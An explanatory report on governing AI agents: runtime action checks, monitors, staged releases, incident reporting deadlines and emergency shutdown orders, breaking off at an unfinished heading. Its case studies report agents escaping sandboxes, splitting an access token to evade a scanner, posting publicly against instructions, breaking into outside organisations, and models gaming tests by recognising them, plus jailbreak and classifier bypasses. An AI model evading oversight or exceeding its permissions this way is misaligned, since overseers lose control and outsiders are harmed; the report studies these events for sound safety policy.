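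Some harms are even harder to count. *Useful Is Not Governable*, an essay by meelod, notes that markets are unusually easy to measure, while a biased hiring decision or a misleading medical summary may not trigger a numerical alarm. For tasks like these, it is usually safer to give an agent narrow permissions or not use one at all.

The retailer also has to plan the restart. A 15-minute pause leaves about $18,000 of refunds waiting, and paying them all at once would trip the limit again. Staff should check those refunds and release them separately.

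### Checking each action in Singapore

Limits on totals leave most individual actions unexamined. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, published a design for checking each one with a group of banks and technology firms. They call it Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR, where "runtime" means while the agent is working. As Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains, every proposed action comes with a record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Software then takes four steps:

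1. It checks the agent's identity against a register.
2. It finds the rules that apply, such as company policies, regulations and the customer's instructions.
3. It decides whether the action may go ahead.
4. It records the decision in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

The software can make one of four decisions. For the refund agent, it might carry out a $60 refund that matches a returned parcel, deny a refund to a different card, or escalate a $900 refund to a clerk. It might also allow a customer's fourth refund of the month but flag it for monitoring, which SAFR calls "observe".

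Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install SAFR. The agent can produce the record before each action, or a gateway can intercept the agent's requests to other systems. The gateway seems safer because it doesn't rely on the agent to declare what it is doing. But it can't check requests that reach the payment system by another route, so the payment system should accept requests only from the gateway.

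SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. Companies including Mastercard, Visa and the bank OCBC have contributed examples of its use. These examples show that companies can apply SAFR to real products, but they are weak evidence about how many harmful actions it would stop.

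The cost depends heavily on how often the software escalates. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the cost of running one bank's customer-service agent, excluding fixed costs. The AI model's usage made up another 20% to 25%. The executive suggests that banks measure how often each checkpoint catches a serious problem or changes what the agent does. The retailer could use the same measurements to decide which refunds no longer need a clerk.

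### Checking whole sequences at OpenAI

An agent can reach a forbidden result through steps that are each permitted. OpenAI met this problem when staff tried out a model built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports unwanted behaviour that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access while it rebuilt the safeguards.

OpenAI's new monitor checks the model's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt less often.

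To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI graded them itself and had designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, so new kinds of failure would be a harder test.

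Letting the user restart the session is convenient, but a user who wants the task finished may dismiss a real alarm. If the agent handles other people's money or data, someone else should decide whether to restart it. This kind of monitor also can't detect a pattern until the agent has taken several steps, some of which may already have done harm. It can therefore supplement caps and restricted permissions but can't replace them.

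### Who may change a limit

Staff who keep running into a limit will want to raise it, sometimes for good reasons. The retailer could let the duty manager lower any limit immediately. A temporary increase might need approval from two people, at least one of whom has no refund targets to meet. A permanent increase would go to the board, and the agent itself could not change any limit.

Temporary increases should expire automatically, as the agent's credentials do. The retailer knows returns will surge after Christmas, so in November the board could approve a limit of $30,000 from 26 December to 10 January.

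Small permanent increases are harder to resist. meelod describes how agents gradually collect powers as someone connects a database or automates a final click, though no single change seems reckless. Limits can drift the same way. If the board raised the $18,000 limit by 10% every month, the limit would exceed $56,000 after a year. The board should therefore compare each request with the original limit and ask what has changed since it chose that number.

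A record of changes makes the drift visible. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) proposes software that logs every rule change and override, records who authorised it, and flags rules that people routinely bypass. Nobody has tested the design, but the retailer could start by counting overrides. If staff override the same limit three times in a month, the board should investigate before anyone approves a fourth. The limit may be wrong, or the agent may be doing work that the board never considered.

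A yearly signature is a weak safeguard by comparison. Knight's chief executive signed the certificate for 2012 five months before the accident, without noticing that it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. It should have certified that the controls complied.

An accident or near miss in one system is a good reason to check the limits on the others. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

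## Releasing an agent in stages

Automatic limits act once a fault has started to show. A staged release keeps the fault small to begin with, by giving a system to more users, or more permissions, step by step, with a check before each step. Suppose the retailer wants to replace the model behind its refund agent, and the new version has passed its tests on old cases. Instead of switching every customer over on the same morning, the board could approve this plan:

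| Stage | What the new version does | Minimum hold | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run | Recommends refunds while the old version pays them | 1 week | Where the versions disagree, clerks find the new one right at least as often |
| First customers | Pays 1% of refunds | 1 week | A clerk checks every refund and finds at most one error |
| Wider group | Pays 9% of refunds | 5 weeks | At most six errors in 30,000 checked refunds, and staff stop the agent within 33 minutes in a surprise drill |
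| Half | Pays 50% of refunds | 2 weeks | Staff stop the agent within 16 minutes in a surprise drill |
| Everyone | Pays all refunds | None | Staff keep the old version ready for another month |

The first group should resemble the customers who come later. Volunteers from the retailer's staff would be forgiving, but they wouldn't try to cheat the agent. A random 1% of orders is better, and it lets the retailer compare the new version with the old one on the same days, so that nobody mistakes the effects of a busy week for a fault in the new version.

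The measures to watch include the errors clerks find, the average refund, complaints, and any attempt to reach a system outside the agent's permissions. The board should write down the conditions for expanding the release before it begins, because a team that has spent months on a new version will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

The hold period is the minimum time before the next stage, however good the results look. The wider group's hold lasts five weeks because the retailer counts its stock once a month, and the count may be the first sign that the agent has refunded goods nobody returned.

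The plan also needs to let the duty manager return to the previous stage at any time, and the old version has to be able to take over even if the new one has stopped working.

### Users, permissions and capabilities

Adding users gradually limits how many people a faulty agent serves, but not how much harm a single action can do. An agent that serves 1% of customers can still leak the whole customer list if it has access to the database.

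Adding permissions gradually limits the worst thing the agent can do. In the retailer's trial run, the new version cannot pay anyone. Later the retailer might let it pay refunds of up to $50, and then up to $400. This is the better method for irreversible actions, where even one mistake is unacceptable.

A developer can also release a model's capabilities in stages. It might publish a smaller version first, or offer the full model but block requests on dangerous subjects. A retailer that rents a model has little control over its capabilities, so it has to stage the release by users and permissions instead.

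### Small stages and slow responses

A small stage makes up for a slow response. The largest share of the work an agent can safely handle is:

share = tolerable loss ÷ (loss per minute at full scale × response time)

For the refund agent, with a tolerable loss of $20,000, a loss of $1,200 a minute and a response time of 168 minutes, the share is 9.9%. If the new version handles no more than that share of refunds, the retailer can stay within its limit without responding faster.

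A good record with 9% of refunds makes a serious fault less likely, but it doesn't reduce the damage if one occurs later. At half of all refunds, the same fault and slow response would cost $100,800. The plan therefore requires faster responses before each expansion. Before the agent can handle half of refunds, staff must be able to stop it within 33 minutes, and the limit falls to 16 minutes before it can handle them all. If staff can't meet these limits, adding a two-hour delay to payments would reduce the loss enough for the agent to handle about a third of refunds.

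### How long to wait

A few hours without a failure are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. By the statistical rule of three, if n independent runs all succeed, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) and falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if the true failure rate were above 3/n, all n runs would succeed less than one time in 20.

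To show that fewer than one refund in 10,000 is wrong, the retailer needs 30,000 clean refunds. How long that takes depends on the size of the stage:

| Share of refunds | Loss if every refund is wrong for 168 minutes | Time to make 30,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 | 104 days |
| 5% | $10,100 | 21 days |
| 10% | $20,200 | 10 days |
| 50% | $100,800 | 2 days |
| 100% | $201,600 | 1 day |

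A very small stage is safe, but people learn from it slowly, so it makes sense to use 1% briefly to catch obvious faults and then move close to the 10% ceiling.

The retailer's plan allows the new version up to six errors in 30,000 refunds, and it shouldn't require zero. The old version gets about one in 10,000 wrong, so an equally good new version would make about three errors and have only a 5% chance of making none. With six allowed, it would pass 97% of the time, while a version with four times the error rate would pass less than 5% of the time. Passing with six errors would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was below about one in 2,500.

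Only refunds that somebody checks count as evidence. Even if the agent made 30,000 refunds in a day, the clerk who samples 12 an hour would need 104 days to check them. Checking them all during the five-week hold would take five full-time clerks and cost about $30,000. If the clerks recognised only half the errors they saw, finding none would show that the error rate was below one in 5,000, not one in 10,000.

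The trial run takes less work and puts no money at risk. The new version can make recommendations on every refund, and clerks need to check only the cases where it disagrees with the old version. If the two disagree on 1% of refunds, clerks have 288 cases a day to check, which takes under ten hours of work. However, nobody will notice a mistake that both versions make.

### What a clean record misses

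The rule of three assumes the runs are independent and future work will resemble past work. Thirty thousand refunds in February, for example, all fall under the same returns policy, so a version that misreads the special Christmas policy could pass every check that month and still make thousands of errors in December.

Some harms also appear only after the hold period ends. A bank may tell the retailer about a fraudulent card months after the refund. The board can extend the hold to cover delays it knows about, but it can't wait for every possible complaint.

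A small stage gives less protection when nobody notices the fault. If the new version handled 9% of refunds and got one in 20 of them wrong, it would lose only $5.40 a minute, but the losses would exceed $20,000 within three days.

Other problems appear only at scale. While the new version handles 1% of orders, a fraudster who has found a way to trick it must place about 100 orders to reach it once. After the full release, every order reaches it, and the trick becomes worth sharing. Agents can also affect one another. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages during the Hugging Face incident, behavior that a trial of a single agent could not have revealed.

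A trial of this size will probably miss very rare disasters. If one run in a million leaked the customer list, the agent would have a 97% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a leak. At full scale, it would leak the list about once every 35 days. No practical hold period would catch the problem, which is one reason to deny the agent the ability to leak the list at all.

### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early staged release of an AI model was that of GPT-2, an OpenAI system that wrote plausible paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but held back the full version, saying it feared people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters straight away, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August,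 and the full model on 5 November.

Between stages, OpenAI looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers who studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. By November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. But two graduate students had already published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, so the delay gave society at most about six months.

Tech Trenches, a blog critical of AI companies, treats GPT-2 as the start of a habit of announcing dangers that attract publicity. People misused GPT-2 little, but that doesn't show whether the caution was justified. OpenAI may have given society time to prepare, or the model may not have been good enough to be worth misusing. The trial would have been more informative if OpenAI had said beforehand what result would count against releasing the next size of the model.

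### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released an update for Windows computers to gather data on possible new attack methods (CrowdStrike, 2024). The update made the software look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations.

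CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, faster than OpenAI stopped its agent in September 2026. But the update had already gone out worldwide, and many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows software was back online by 29 July, ten days after the update, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

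If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a random 1% of those computers and waited 90 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Security companies have a reason to hurry, because attackers can strike before an update arrives, but this update was only meant to collect information, so the delay would have done little harm.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the kind of update that caused the outage had skipped the tests and reviews that CrowdStrike already applied to its software updates. An organisation can make the same mistake with an agent if it releases new models in stages but sends new instructions to every copy at once, since both can change what the agent does.

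CrowdStrike has since promised to release in stages, starting with a small subset of systems and then expanding while monitoring how the computers perform (*PIR Executive Summary*, 2024).

### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, some of OpenAI's staff tried out a long-running model that had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they hit a restriction. According to OpenAI, this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment where it was supposed to work.

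In one internal evaluation, OpenAI had an agent work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the agent to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The agent spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted on GitHub. In another task, it tried to retrieve private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked it for using an access token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran.

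OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added the monitor that checks whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. On 20 July, several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention since the model's return.

The limited release let OpenAI find these problems before many people were using the model. But limiting the number of users did not keep the effects inside the company. Although OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Publishing the training method did no harm, but if the post had contained a customer's password, OpenAI couldn't have taken that back either.

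thezvi praises the pause but objects that OpenAI mostly got better at catching the model's attempts, without removing its tendency to make them. OpenAI did retrain the model, so it went further than adding a monitor. However, it published no figures on how often the model still tried to get around restrictions. Nor did it say how many people had access, how long the pause lasted or what result the model needed before it could return. A company in this position should count blocked attempts as well as successful ones, because a more capable model may succeed where this one failed.

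### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic released its Mythos models in 2026 by limiting both who could use them and what they would do. Its own announcements give these dates:

| Date | Who could use the model | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff, with an early version of Mythos Preview | A 24-hour safety review came first |
| 7 April | About 50 partner organisations | Defensive cybersecurity only |
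| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, as they qualified | Each had to meet security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, with Fable 5; partners, with Mythos 5 | Fable 5 blocked most requests about cybersecurity and biology |
| 12 June | Nobody | A US government order led Anthropic to switch both off |
| 1 July | The public again, with Fable 5; some US organisations had regained Mythos 5 | Stricter cybersecurity filter on Fable 5 |
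| 9 November | The public, with Fable 5.2; approved applicants, with Mythos 5.2 | Applicants must have a suitable use in security or biology |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains the restriction in April. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability could help defenders repair their software but also help attackers break in. According to a footnote, Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction.

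Besides learning about the model, Anthropic wanted this release to give defenders time to prepare, a purpose the retailer's plan lacks. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and predicts that many other companies will have similar models within six to 12 months. It also says that checking, reporting and repairing the flaws has become the slow part. Early access only helps if software owners fix the flaws before attackers get comparable tools.

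The restriction on users was imperfect. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

In June, Anthropic widened access from about 200 organisations to the general public in one step. To compensate, it restricted capability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and admitted that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests.

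Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests, and found none. If each hour were an independent attempt, the rule of three would put the success rate below about one in 333 hours. That is encouraging, but attackers among hundreds of millions of users could put in 333 hours quickly. The UK AI Security Institute also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. Anthropic said that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to detect before anyone used them widely. It keeps records of Fable 5's traffic for 30 days to help detect them.

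By 12 June, the US government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because older models could find the same software flaws. The company still trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

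Anthropic has since loosened the filters. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), early testing of Fable 5.2 in November produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the safeguards equally strong. Starting with strict filters is sensible, since a company can relax them after release more easily than it can undo the harm from loose ones.

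The same article describes a test of the models' behaviour in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But the 5.2 models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the test, which is another reason to watch a new model in limited real use before releasing it more widely.

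### Where staging fails

A developer can't recall a model's weights, the files that contain everything it learned, after publishing them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer in June because the model ran on servers that the company and its partners controlled. Nobody could do that with GPT-2 after November 2019, since anyone with a copy could keep running it. A developer that plans to publish weights can still offer the model through its own servers first, and it should demand much stronger evidence before publishing than before any earlier step.

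Many risks also begin before anyone outside the company uses the model. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before its partners did, and the *System Card* describes problematic actions by early internal versions. For the first time, Anthropic held a model for a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, to reduce the risk that it would damage the company's own systems. But a one-day review can't reveal how a model behaves during a week-long task. A release plan should therefore treat a company's own staff as the first group, with limited permissions and their own hold period. Staff often have access to more sensitive systems than any customer does. Anthropic has since added a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

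A developer that delays a release can lose its lead over competitors. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei's estimate that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. If a rival released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, attackers could use that one, and Anthropic's restraint would protect fewer people. But the retailer would lose the same amount of money to a faulty refund agent whatever other shops did, so it has good reason to finish its hold period even if a competitor doesn't.

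The hardest problem is that a company usually decides for itself whether it has met its own conditions. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June, it released Fable 5 and said its safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic had spent months on them and had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, so they may have become ready that week. But it hadn't published a pass mark that outsiders could check them against.

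Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model until the company itself is satisfied with its security and alignment work. A company could answer this criticism by publishing its conditions before each stage and having someone else decide whether it has met them. Anthropic has taken a step towards this by promising US government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Outside organisations including METR and the UK AI Security Institute also tested the November models before release, but Anthropic still decides whether the results are good enough.

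## Reporting deadlines and emergency orders

If a company misjudges its own safeguards, someone outside may have to intervene. A public authority can issue an emergency order, a binding instruction to restrict or shut down a system at once. The authority usually learns of a problem from the company, so the wait before an order takes effect includes the time needed for the company to detect and report the problem, for officials to decide, and for the system to be shut down.

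### How soon companies must report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The table compares the code's deadlines, taken from the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, with the requirements of the Act and two US state laws.

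| Rule | Trigger and deadline | When the clock starts | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident: "without undue delay" | Not specified | Yes, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure: 2 days. Serious cybersecurity breach: 5 days. Death: 10 days. Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment: 15 days | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved | Yes, for companies that signed |
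| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure: 2 days. Death: 10 days. Other serious incidents: 15 days | When the provider becomes aware of the incident | Probably little effect before the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident: 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
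| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident: 72 hours | When the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that one has happened | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. New York's definitions are similar.

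Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so California could have required a report only under the deception clause. That clause might apply because the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception of OpenAI, though a lawyer could dispute this.

The EU code covers that incident more clearly, as a serious cybersecurity breach. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so its five-day deadline was 25 July. It gave the Commission at least an informal warning before then, since it went public on 21 July and Commission officials said both companies had briefed them before their incidents became public (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Even so, the Commission probably learned of the attack about a week after it ended.

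All these deadlines depend on what the company knows, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI's five days had not begun, because OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. The code partly deals with this by committing developers to check media reports and incident databases, and to give outsiders a way to report problems. Reporting can still take a long time. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* describes a report about agents that took over a website in the spring. The Commission confirmed in September that it had the report but would not say when it arrived.

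Regulators are also unlikely to hear about near misses. Under the code, a developer includes data on near misses when it reports a serious incident, and can leave that data out of the initial report. In May and June, OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages where they shouldn't have been able to, but the messages had not yet clearly caused serious harm. A regulator that wants such warnings would need a separate rule requiring developers to report them.

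None of the AI rules in the table is likely to require the retailer to report a faulty refund agent. But if the agent leaked European customers' personal data, EU data protection law would generally give the retailer 72 hours to tell the authorities.

### The European Commission's inquiry

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, with access to source code. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

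People disagree about how strong that last power is. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* describes it as a power to block models from the market. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), says the Commission's AI Office can't restrict models and that fines are the most it can impose. In practice the two descriptions are close, because officials can't shut a model off themselves. The Commission asks for a recall and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales, or €15 million if that is higher.

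The Commission's first big case shows how long the ordinary procedure takes:

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack | 10 |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 22 |
| 14 October | The press reports information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | 95 |
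| 24 November | The Commission receives the companies' replies | 136 |
| 4 December | The press reports that formal proceedings are planned | 146 |

The inquiry also covers Anthropic, whose Claude models broke into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a testing partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the real internet. The Commission wants to know how many such incidents occurred, whether any affected European companies, and how the developers have changed their risk assessments.

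Bloomberg expects the EU to open formal proceedings in December or January, five to seven months after the break-in (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December.

Some of this delay was unavoidable. The Commission had no enforcement powers for the first three weeks, and The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that its enforcement unit had 36 people. By early September the Commission had sent general information requests to more than 30 AI companies. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An investigation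 that may end in a large fine needs evidence that will stand up in court, so it can reasonably take months, which makes it too slow to rely on for stopping an agent.

### Does the AI Act cover a test that escapes?

The Commission may not have jurisdiction, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real companies during tests that were supposed to be isolated.

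The Commission told MLex in September that a developer's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, and that officials would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this left too much legal uncertainty. In October a Commission official gave a simpler reading, quoted by Punto Informatico, that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

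On that reading, the Act applies only after an agent gets out, so it can't require a company to build a stronger test environment beforehand. The Commission would do better to rely on Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them as well as from selling them. A poor risk assessment is a failure that happens before any escape, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may see the incidents this way.

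Article 55 applies to companies that provide models on the EU market, so OpenAI could still argue that it doesn't cover a model nobody can buy yet. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, if it was already on sale. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* calls only the other model "unreleased". Exempting unreleased models would most protect a company that had never released anything, however dangerous its tests were.

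### The US order of June 2026

The US government moved much faster in June. Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, about a way to bypass some of the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, they gave it a 90-minute deadline at 1 p.m. without providing any details of the threat.

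Anthropic received a written order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access at about 10 p.m., less than five hours later and about a day after Amazon's call.

The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, wherever they were, unless the company obtained an export licence. It didn't require Anthropic to shut down either model, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

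The reasons for the order are harder to establish than the times. The letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When lawmakers pressed him, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic reports that researchers from the centre tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

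Anthropic's tests also suggest that the alarm was exaggerated. In one case, Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report after Anthropic gave it to her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for not taking the problem seriously. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was, but most of that evidence came from Anthropic.

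Few safeguards applied to the order, which took the form of an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler said such letters, unlike licence applications, don't require review by other departments. Commerce has often used them to restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

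The order may also have been unlawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, while the order covered every foreign national. People who use Fable 5 also never receive the model itself, so it is doubtful that Anthropic exported anything. Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its replies. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

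The government could act within a day because the conditions were unusually good. It knew which model it was worried about and who ran it, and another company had already detected the problem. Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone, and it obeyed immediately. Reversing the decision took much longer. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and the controls on both models ended after 18 days.

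### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which would set out a written procedure for such orders. The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

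These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. That means one of the following, outside structured testing:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
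- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or shutdown systems
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights

The order would have to be proportionate. Under the bill, officials must also consider requiring companies to prepare smaller steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. Like the retailer's duty manager, a cabinet secretary whose only option is a full shutdown might wait too long.

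After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would check this and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and if the secretary did not respond, the request would count as refused. The company would therefore have an answer within a week, compared with the 18 days it took to end the June controls. It could also go to a federal appeals court.

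Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. Breaking the rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill probably wouldn't have allowed the June order. Amazon's researchers had found a way to misuse Fable 5, but the model hadn't resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused known damage. The secretary can act only once an incident "has occurred". Some of the triggers don't require damage, so the secretary can sometimes act before any is done, but the bill gives the secretary no power over a model that is merely likely to cause a disaster.

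### Would the bill have covered Hugging Face?

The bill's sponsors evidently wrote it without knowing about the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Lieu's copy of the text is dated 13 July, the day the attack ended and more than a week before OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. News reports nonetheless presented the bill as a response to OpenAI's disclosure, which Anadolu, for example, calls its immediate catalyst. The incident may have helped the sponsors attract attention.

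The bill fits the incident badly, partly because the agents escaped during an evaluation and the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that agents on the open internet had left any controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

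The bill also may not cover the unreleased model. It applies only to companies that offer a system to others and earn money from it. OpenAI would qualify through its public models, but a court would have to decide whether the bill's phrase "a covered technology of such covered entity" includes models that only OpenAI's staff can use. A laboratory with no large commercial product would not be covered.

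The bill might apply more clearly to September's incident, in which an agent sent some questions to a public chatbot, because that happened during training rather than a test. Congress could close the gap by excluding only the behaviour a test was meant to produce, and only while the effects stay inside the test environment. It could also explicitly cover internal models.

### Objections to a kill switch

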